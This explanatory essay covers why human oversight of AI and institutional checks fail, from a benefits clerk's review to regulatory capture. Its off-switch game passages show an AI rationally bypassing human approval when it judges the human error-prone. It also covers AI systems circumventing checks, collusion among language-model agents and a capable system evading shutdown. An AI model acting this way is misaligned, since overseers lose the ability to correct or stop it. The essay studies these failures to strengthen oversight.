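# How human oversight and institutional checks on powerful AI systems fail

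## What oversight is and what it means for it to fail

Human oversight of an AI system means that people with the power to intervene in it deliberately monitor it to reduce harm. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan is exercising oversight, and so is a safety officer who can withdraw a model from use. Institutional checks are the boards, auditors, regulators, courts and legislatures that can see, delay, correct or stop what an organisation or its AI system does. Governments rely on both. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

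Oversight fails easily. An overseer may miss an error, or notice it and have no way to act. A regulator may know only what the company it regulates chooses to report. Some of these weaknesses are accidental, some benefit someone, and in other cases someone found a way around a sound check. Oversight that exists on paper but cannot or does not change outcomes is nominal oversight, and outsiders have difficulty distinguishing it from real oversight.

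### Monitoring plus the power to intervene

Computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists have long used the word "oversight" for different things. In the summer of 2025, researchers from these fields, along with philosophers and human factors specialists, spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, trying to find common ground. The main outcome was a general framework, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in full.

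They define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because the activity must be deliberate, reducing risk by luck doesn't count, and an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it. Those people monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or a professional norm. When something is wrong, they intervene by correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case upwards or having the system retrained. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and having a person present is not enough.

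The framework separates a task from its oversight and splits oversight into at least three layers. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to flag bleeding on head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects one patient's report before it does damage. In the systemic layer, a designer checks results across many patients for drift (a decline in the model's accuracy as conditions change) and retrains the tool. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces legal and contractual duties, and may use patient reports to demand that retraining. None of these layers can replace another. Someone reviewing one scan at a time won't discover that the tool does worse on one group of patients, because that pattern only appears across many cases. Monthly figures can show the pattern, but they come too late to correct the report of a patient being treated today.

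### Four conditions, and a clerk who loses them

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer reduces risk only if they have all of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

A clerk in a benefits office reviews an AI system's draft decisions on housing support claims, and none goes out until she approves it. The system has drafted a refusal for a cleaner whose employer paid her four months of overdue wages at once. It wrongly treated the lump sum as regular income, which put her over the limit. A competent person with the file open would see the mistake.

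Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the system or its effects. Suppose the clerk spots the mistake and presses "overturn", but the button sends the cleaner's claim back to the same system, which refuses it again on the same figures. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-option. Office politics can have the same effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a case from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.

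The clerk may instead have a button that works but no access to the file. Her screen shows only "income above limit". She lacks epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation she is deciding in. Gaube and colleagues break this kind of knowledge into steps. In her case, the payslip has to be available to her, she has to notice it, and she has to understand that four months of back pay is not a monthly wage. If any of these steps fails, she will approve the refusal in good faith. She also needs to know what her intervention would do, such as whether overturning the decision gets the cleaner paid this week or starts a new assessment that takes until spring.

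Even with both the file and the button, the clerk can still fail if she lacks self-control, which in this account means being able to decide for any course of action open to her and then follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. By four in the afternoon, the clerk has approved two hundred correct decisions. Approval fatigue (the loss of attention that follows many routine requests for approval) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong) both push her towards pressing the button again. Her lack of self-control may be caused by the job, and if the job would defeat any normal person's attention, replacing her will not help.

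Finally, suppose the reviewer is informed, empowered and alert, but her bonus depends on how many claims she closes, and she must write a justification for each decision she overturns. She sees that a refusal is mistaken and approves it anyway. She lacks fitting intentions, meaning the wish to reduce risk with due regard for the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had declared, went wrong in roughly this way. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions because staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to stop a bad notice. That is debatable, since the conditions overlap when an employee expects trouble for every notice she stops and so has less power than her job description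 suggests.

The loss of one condition is enough to make the whole review fail. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a rough measure for judging supervision that shows why. It multiplies the share of cases covered by the share of errors detected and the share of detected errors remedied. If the clerk reviews every claim, notices 40 per cent of the wrong refusals and gets half of those corrected, the result is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so one wrong refusal in five is put right. If any factor is zero, so is the product. The clerk detects no errors if she lacks the file or the concentration, and remedies none if she lacks the button or the will to press it.

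Most real losses are partial, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They reached their conditions by argument, drawing on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. They leave it largely to experiments to show which working arrangements help or hurt each condition.

This clerk may not be an overseer at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. The clerk is a gate because no decision leaves the office without her approval, which makes her part of the process that produces the decision. An overseer is a switch. The process would run without her, but she can stop it or change its result. On this view, a person who approves everything is not an overseer just because the process needs her approval. One person may hold both roles, but she is then judging a process she also runs, and it is hard to stay detached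 enough to judge it well. One remedy Baum and Laux propose is to place an independent overseer at a higher layer.

### The chain of checks above her

Several levels of oversight sit above the clerk. Gaube and colleagues use a model from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which risk management runs from staff through management and organisations to regulators and government. In the benefits case the nearest check is her employer, which sets her quota, can see how often she overturns a decision and can switch the system off. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that operators themselves should have authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal, and that an organisation needs a set route for settling disagreements. The system's developer can compare results across many offices and retrain the model, provided the offices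 share their results. An outside auditor can sample the decision logs and report on them, but usually cannot change a decision. A regulator may be able to order changes or impose a fine. A court can annul the refusal if the cleaner brings a case. The legislature can rewrite the rules behind the whole scheme, but it is the slowest of these checks.

Sterz and colleagues think their definition is broad enough for many roles besides the overseer's, and it fits bodies above the overseer quite well. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group lacked causal power, since by the EDPS's account it could not alter how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but never got proper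 epistemic access, because it was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

A long chain is also less reassuring than it looks, because the people higher up work largely from records made by those below them. If the clerk approves everything, her manager sees an override rate near zero and may conclude that the system is accurate. The auditor sees a human signature on every decision in the sample, and a judge learns that an official reviewed the claim. Engineers call this a common cause, a single fault that defeats several checks at once. Manheim and Homewood point out that adding reviewers helps if the existing ones are merely fallible, but not if they lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure. An appeal is valuable partly because the cleaner brings her own payslip, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the clerk's review.

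### Oversight and control

Most of the upper links also act late. Manheim and Homewood build their paper on the distinction between control and oversight. They use "control" only for operational measures that act before or while a system runs to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for policy and governance or for measures taken after the event, and it works mainly by detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. A hard-coded rule that the system may not refuse a claim without itemised income would be control, as would the clerk's correction if she makes it before the letter goes out. An audit of last year's logs would be oversight.

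This usage is narrower than the more common sense, found in the Dagstuhl definition, which counts real-time intervention as oversight. The line between control and oversight can also be hard to draw. A factory with an inspector at the end of the production line is either one system with a control inside it or a line plus an overseer, and management can choose which. But the distinction makes clear, as the wider sense does not, that oversight can prevent harm only where there is a control for it to trigger. An alarm is no use to a person who cannot stop the machine. After-the-fact checks suit reversible harms, since an audit may get the cleaner her money with interest but will not undo an eviction.

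Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful oversight of AI is often missing where it is possible, and that in many settings it is impossible because the system is too fast or nobody understands it well enough. One of their examples is language models that change code in large programs. Tests can check the result, but watching the changes as they happen is of little use when even the programs' own developers often cannot foresee the effects. They argue that anyone who claims to supervise a system should state which risks the method addresses, what the human does, how the method can fail, and how and when somebody reviews it. Very little oversight meets that standard, though the paper reviews concepts and literature and does not count deployed systems. They also sometimes suggest that missing documentation proves more than it does. It shows that an outsider cannot verify the oversight, but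 a hospital with poor paperwork may still have excellent radiologists.

### Accident, convenience and circumvention

If the verdict is at least half right, why would so many organisations run reviews that do so little? Suppose the clerk has ninety seconds for each claim.

The weakness may be unintended. Perhaps the agency tested the system on simple claims, for which ninety seconds was enough, and nobody revised the figure when harder claims arrived. In that case, whoever designed the review would be glad to hear about the problem.

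Or management knows that ninety seconds is too short but keeps the limit because longer reviews would cost money and reveal errors that someone would have to answer for. *Humanwashing* (2026) lists the promise of human oversight among AI developers' most popular answers to people sceptical of automated decisions. A review meant to reassure people can do so without catching any errors. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is quite different from Manheim and Homewood's definition. They stress that control is relative to a particular person or group. By their definition, an agency that wants to spend less on benefits may be entirely in control even though the cleaner has lost control.

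Circumvention is a different kind of failure because it requires a check that would have worked. Suppose the agency spends a full twenty minutes reviewing every refusal above a certain sum, and a manager has large claims split so that each part falls below it. The review is as good as before, but it no longer applies to those claims. Manheim and Homewood similarly distinguish a user who circumvents a control by retraining an AI model to remove its safeguards from a developer who never built the control. An AI model could also be the one to circumvent a check. Chin and colleagues note that Google DeepMind already counts the possibility of a model undermining human control among its risks.

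In all these versions the cleaner gets the same letter, and the log has the same entry: refused, reviewed, approved. The EDPS recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which would show that the clerk misses wrong refusals but not why she has only ninety seconds. The evidence for that is in minutes, budget papers and private messages, and the people who hold them have the most to lose by handing them over. Even complete access might not settle the question, because saving money is a legitimate motive and a manager who deliberately never asks whether ninety seconds is enough leaves no evidence. Manheim and Homewood observe that firms have reason not to look very hard for their own failures. The origin can also change over time. If management notices in March a slip made in January and decides to live with it, the slip has become a convenience, quite possibly with no document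 recording the change.

This is why Manheim and Homewood say that a claim of oversight is indistinguishable from safety-washing, or performing safety for an audience, unless there are documents that outsiders can review. This also hurts the honest agency, which cannot prove that its ninety seconds was a mistake.

The clerk's signature is the easiest thing in the file to find, and Gaube and colleagues warn that blame for a failure can shift from designers and organisations to the individual overseer. On Sterz and colleagues' account, blaming the overseer is often mistaken as well as unjust, because a person who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if she signed off on the decision.

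## Formal models of when a check works

An overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions, but few people have all of these in full. Formal models can show how much is enough in simplified cases. They reduce an office or a laboratory to a few players, moves and payoffs, which makes it possible to work out when a check improves the result and when it makes things worse. The answers are only as reliable as the models' assumptions, some of which are very strong.

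### The off-switch game

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it achieves nothing once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is, and she knows.

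Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should wait, because her veto adds 4 to the value of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information about what she wants, which cannot hurt a rational player who is acting alone.

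Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the expected value of waiting for her decision is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the value of acting at once. If e is higher, the robot serves her better by acting without waiting.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad because, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its best guess would stop deferring to anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. The calculation does not require that confidence to be justified, so an overconfident robot can bypass a human whose judgement is better than its own. Only experiments can show how often overseers actually err.

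A fixed error rate is crude, since people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a human who errs mostly over trifles. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her vetoes, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her responsiveness. The second term is what the robot would lose if her vetoes were random. The paper's example of a negative sum is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of a big red button would depend little on how well the car was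 driving.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends a message about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. That uncertainty is not sufficient, because the robot may still have reason to override someone whose decisions are unreliable, such as a toddler.

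Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company that sells useful robots therefore has a commercial reason to reduce that doubt, even though doing so makes the robots less deferential.

The game's main weakness is that it assumes the robot wants what the human wants. The proof doesn't cover AI systems with other goals, and it doesn't show how to build one with the right goal. The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

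### When the AI knows something the overseer does not

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some deletion code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

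| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user on version 1.0 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user on version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code can do little damage, and a user on version 1.0 would refuse it only because it might be modern. So even an assistant that shares the user's goals exactly, and works for a perfectly rational user, has a reason to act without her approval half the time.

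Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

In the cases in between, telling the human more can make the AI ask her less. In a variant of the example, when the user sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, the best policy is for the assistant always to wait. When she sees the full number, the best policy is for it to run one of two types of code without asking. The full number lets her make finer distinctions, but only if she knows which type of code she is judging, and she can tell because the assistant asks about only one type. Explicit communication helps if the channel is wide enough. In the file example, a single word from the assistant, "legacy" or "modern", would let the user decide every case correctly and raise the average to 2. But when a channel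 is too narrow to convey everything the AI has seen, widening it slightly can weaken oversight. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Every bypass in these games raises the payoff that human and AI share. Garber and colleagues argue that people could still object, because a payoff function may leave out part of what they care about, and a person may well care about being asked. The examples show that such situations can arise, but the paper leaves open how often they do. It also assumes a human who is rational, loses nothing by answering and plays only one round.

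In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or step in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private knowledge on both sides and works through an example that is closer to an ordinary accident. A warehouse robot proposes a fast pick from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator cannot see. The pick is worth 430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She puts the chance of damage at 30 per cent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve the pick if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts her answer, makes the pick without asking, and brings the stack down.

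She would have stepped in if she had thought damage more than about 34 per cent likely, and her estimate was close to that. The remedy is for the robot to ask only when it has found a hazard, and for her to know this. She can then infer from a request that the rack is damaged, and she stops the pick. This is worth 96 more per round than never asking, averaged over sound and damaged racks and over the kinds of operator the robot might be working for.

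This matters for offices like the benefits clerk's. She must approve every claim, so she can't infer from a claim's arrival whether it is doubtful. She could if the system sent her only the doubtful claims, provided that it could recognise them and that its developer had no reason to keep them from her. Tong's model assumes both conditions, since the robot has information about the bracket and shares the operator's payoff.

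### A supervisor with something to gain

In all these games, the overseer and the person she protects have the same interests, but in Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) their interests differ. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch the agent. Tirole argues that coalitions inside such a hierarchy can greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

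Suppose a government agency pays a contractor to run its benefits system. The job may be hard or easy, and only the contractor knows which. To make sure the work gets done either way, the agency offers terms that leave the contractor £100,000 better off if the job is easy. It also hires an auditor, who sometimes finds documents proving that the job is easy. The auditor cannot forge such proof, but he can hide it and report that he found nothing. The contractor would pay up to £100,000 for that, and both would gain at the agency's expense.

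The agency can prevent this by paying the auditor at least as much for the evidence as the contractor could offer him to stay silent. A covert payment, such as a promise of future work, is usually worth less to the auditor than it costs the contractor. If favours that cost the contractor £100,000 are worth £60,000 to the auditor, a bonus of just over £60,000 for each proof would keep him honest.

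The cost to the agency depends on the auditor's attitude to risk. If he finds proof in one audit out of four, the bonus averages £15,000 an audit. An auditor indifferent to risk would accept a basic fee £15,000 lower, so his honesty would cost the agency nothing. But Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk, as most people do, and demands compensation for an income that depends on luck. The agency can reduce the bonus by paying the contractor less for good performance, which gives him less to gain from keeping the secret, but he then makes less effort. It can also do without the auditor and the information he would provide. In each case the threat of collusion leaves the agency worse off, even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

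The contractor could also pay the supervisor not to monitor at all, so that there is never any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) model this kind of collusion in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and find that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce evidence. That condition may not hold for advanced AI, where a thorough evaluation may be expensive and still inconclusive.

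In Tirole's model, players recalculate what collusion is worth to them, so removing the gain should end it. Experiments with language-model agents suggest that habit matters too. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents kept colluding after the reward that had started the collusion was gone. Replacing one of the agents while the reward remained did not help, because collusion re-formed around the newcomer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends rotation for AI systems, among other remedies from human institutions, but this result suggests that rotation may not work while the reward remains.

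The model gives the amount a principal must pay when the possible bribe is known and the two colluders can trust each other to keep a bargain, but it cannot be used to estimate how common such bargains are. It also leaves out most of what people mean by capture, since a regulator may come to serve an industry without receiving anything he would recognise as a bribe.

### The arithmetic of layers

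If one check may be weak or corrupt, the natural response is to add more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection.

In that advice, the independence of the checks matters more than their number. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. But a common cause, such as a forged log on which they all rely, might defeat all three at once 5 per cent of the time. The joint miss rate would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, so about 510 of every 10,000 faults would get through instead of 10.

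Adding a fourth check of the same kind barely lowers the rate, to 5.0 per cent, whereas halving the common cause lowers it to 2.6 per cent.

The problem is also hard to detect by testing the checks one at a time. Suppose each of the three misses 10 per cent of faults in separate tests, and half of those misses come from the common cause. All three will then miss about 5 per cent of faults together, fifty times the 0.1 per cent that the test scores would suggest if the checks failed independently. Finding this out requires comparing which faults each check missed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether techniques for making AI safe could fail together in this way, and notes that all of them depend on people who write code and on devices that can malfunction. Checks that use AI models may also share the models' errors.

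Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that faults occur at random, but an opponent who knows the three checks will look for a fault that passes all of them. The joint miss rate for that fault is 100 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that layered defence is unlikely to be enough on its own because it focuses on accidents and malfunctions.

### Sagan on redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer of checks can do harm. In the models so far, an extra layer was useless at worst. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites. Sagan thought this could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

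Adding a component can add a new common cause of failure. Every additional guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. If one guard in a hundred is, a force of five contains at least one traitor about 5 per cent of the time, and a force of twenty about 18 per cent. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Don Norman, 2004) discusses this reasoning and gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose separate hydraulic lines ran close enough together for a single failure to cut them all.

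Sagan's next reason is shirking, in which people watch something less carefully when they know others are watching it too. *Redundancy and Reliability* derives this from self-interest. If monitoring takes effort and everyone benefits from it, each member of a larger team does less, and the larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one.

The last is overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because the safeguards seem strong. In the arithmetic above, going from one check to three partly linked ones cuts the faults that slip through from 1,000 in 10,000 to about 510. If the added checks lead the company to take risks that double the number of faults, about 1,020 slip through, roughly as many as with one check.

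How strong are these effects? Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply that appeared alongside Sagan's article, shows how much rides on the answer. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each addition takes 15 percentage points off everyone. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, points out that an equally simple assumption, under which each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, gives a very different curve. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force as a whole performs as follows:

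| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's numbers, the site should stop at two guards. With a multiplier of 0.85, it should stop at about five, because beyond that the force slowly weakens, to about 70 per cent at fifteen guards, though it never collapses. With 0.95, the force stays close to 100 per cent, and hiring too many guards wastes only money. Bunn adds that no public data showed which curve is right, and that some effects favour a larger force. Its guards may be less likely to run away because they expect to lose a fight. A larger force can also require that two people are always present at critical points, and it can survive one traitor more easily than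 a force of five can.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common causes made the system backfire and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation did not cause it to backfire. A simulation tests whether an argument is consistent, not whether guards behave as the argument assumes. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already had to undergo. Sagan's article is best read as a reason to test each added layer of AI oversight together with the existing layers, rather than as a reason to have fewer layers.

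### Independence under an extreme gap in ability

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that institutions can hold experts to account only because the two sides think in roughly comparable ways. If an AI system were far more capable than everyone who oversees it, Rost argues, that gap would cause several checks to fail together.

Rost begins with central banks, which know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. A bank is held accountable in three ways. It publishes its reasoning, it must justify itself to the legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. These checks are separate, so if the published minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governor and see for themselves whether inflation is on target. All three checks would fail for a superintelligent system with a limited public mandate, such as checking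 compliance with treaties, because each check needs someone who can evaluate the system independently, and nobody could. People could not follow its published reasoning, and the legislature could not judge its answers. Nor could anyone tell whether its results were good enough to justify keeping it, because the system may understand the measures of success, and how to influence them, better than its judges do.

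In the model of layered checks, Rost's claim means that the common cause, which defeats every check at once, becomes more frequent as the gap between the AI and its overseers widens. If it occurs 5 per cent of the time, three checks miss about 5 per cent of faults. If it occurs half the time they miss about half, and if it always occurs they catch nothing. The mechanism is plausible, and it fits Garber and colleagues' result that an AI which knows everything the human knows has no need to ask her. But their result also limits the claim, because a human veto keeps some value, however clever the AI is, as long as people know something about what they want that the AI does not.

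Rost's argument is close to circular. Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the checks, so checks that depend on evaluation fail under a radical gap almost by definition. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that a framework built on democratic theory was bound to condemn rule by a superintelligence, by using the same framework to reach mixed verdicts on existing institutions. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a real AI system would ever create a radical gap, and whether it would do so for every check at once.

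The contrast with the present is also too sharp, because checks in ordinary institutions are often less independent than they look. The clerk's manager, her auditor and the judge may all rely on the same signature. Rost's account of the 2008 financial crisis describes fragmented supervision, thin capital requirements and a lack of system-wide oversight making each other worse, with no superintelligence involved. This supports Rost's mechanism but undermines the idea that it appears only in the extreme case.

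Not every check requires overseers to understand the system's reasoning. A person can verify a finished sudoku that she could never have solved, and a spending limit works whether or not anybody understands the purchases. Rost claims a shared prerequisite for only three of the framework's six requirements: legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination. The other three, which are the ability to correct or shut down the system, limits on its scope, and resilience when it fails, are at risk for other reasons. For instance, a sufficiently capable system might get around the off switch, and this threatens shutdown more than overseers' lack of understanding does.

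Rost also considers only a single system, but acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check one another. That would help only if they did not share errors or collude. Rost's hypothetical arrangement includes one check that requires no understanding to trigger, a mandate that lapses unless people renew it. But legislators who cannot judge the results may renew it every time.

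## Why organisations and governments create weak checks

The people who set up checks may not want them to work well, unlike the principal in Tirole's model, who pays to keep the auditor honest. A legislature often negotiates an agency's powers with groups that would prefer no agency at all, and a company usually designs the review of its own products. Several theories attribute weak checks to such interests. Most come from research on railways, banks, schools and employers, so they apply to AI largely by analogy.

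### Opponents who help to write the rules

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, a group that wants an industry regulated may win enough support to create an agency, but seldom enough to write the law alone. Its opponents therefore bargain for a structure that will hold the agency back. They ask for rights to appeal and delay, appointment rules that let politicians interfere, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences.

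The winners also damage the agency. They fear that their opponents will take power after a future election, so they protect the agency with rigid mandates that they would never choose on technical grounds. Presidents then add their own layer of control. One of Moe's cases is OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. Labour groups burdened it with awkward mechanisms to force it to act, and business groups secured a fragmented structure as their part of the compromise.

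Zegart's *Flawed by Design* finds that even national security agencies face opponents inside the government who don't want them to work well. In the late 1940s the Navy, War, State and Justice departments fought to protect their own intelligence services, and the CIA began without the legal authority its role required. Navy opposition crippled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the body of senior military commanders, for nearly forty years. The National Security Council was just as badly designed, but several presidents used loopholes in its founding law to rebuild its staff. A badly designed body can therefore recover if someone powerful wants it to work and the law leaves room for changes.

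If opponents weakened an AI regulator in this way, the drafting history should show it. A telling sign would be a clause that slows the agency, proposed without a technical reason by a group that had opposed creating it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a plainer case in the US Department of Agriculture. It argues that the farm lobby backed a reorganisation of the department because the lobby wanted more compliant bureaus.

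But a procedure that slows an agency may also protect it from undue influence. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, count judicial review, public comment and standardised cost-benefit analysis among the American government's defences against undue industry influence. The losing groups in Moe's theory ask for very similar things. A right of appeal in an AI law could therefore be sabotage or ordinary fairness, and we can't tell which from the text of the law. Moe's theory is also hard to refute, because a rigid structure can be attributed to the winners' fears and a loose one to the losers' demands. Legislators who are in a hurry and barely understand the technology can also produce a confused mandate when nobody is trying to weaken the law.

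### Capture

A regulator or auditor is captured when it comes to serve those it is meant to check, which can happen at any point in an agency's life. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state has powers that no firm has, such as barring new competitors from a market. A rule that does this may be worth millions to each of a few producers while costing each consumer very little, so the producers have good reason to lobby and fund campaigns, while consumers have little reason even to learn about the rule. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

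Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, but to 7,000 for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across 48 states, limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, where the average railway haul was longer (so trucks were less of a threat), and where roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although Stigler described all three factors as significant. The results suggest that railways influenced the limits, but not that private interests explain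 everything, because Stigler included road quality to represent public concern about damage to highways.

The equivalent in AI would be a licensing rule that only the largest developers could afford to follow. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape rules in this way. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that the technology industry has seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Moss and Carpenter think firms in general now more often pursue what they call corrosive capture, the weakening or removal of regulation. In an AI law, rules that keep competitors out would burden newcomers without reducing risk, whereas corrosive capture would produce exemptions and delays that suit a company's product plans better than they address the danger.

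In Tirole's model, the supervisor has to receive something for his silence. Dal Bó's 2006 review of the theory builds on the same kind of three-level model but also covers regulators who hope for industry jobs, firms that lobby by supplying information, and firms that apply pressure. Information may be the most important of these for AI. A regulator that can't test a model itself has to ask the developer what the model can do and which safeguards are practical. The developer may answer truthfully but choose what to mention, and the regulator then picks from the options the developer described. Ball notes that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate, and AI policy experts have told interviewers that one way companies gain influence is by controlling information.

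Over time, regulators may also adopt the industry's worldview and sincerely believe that advancing its agenda serves the public. James Kwak, a legal scholar, calls this cultural capture, and told ProMarket that it is more an outcome than a strategy. Asking whether the regulator could have reached a different answer is therefore a better test than looking for a secret deal. If an agency takes its definition of a dangerous capability from a developer's submission and has no staff or equipment to check it, outsiders can learn very little from the fact that it agrees with the developer.

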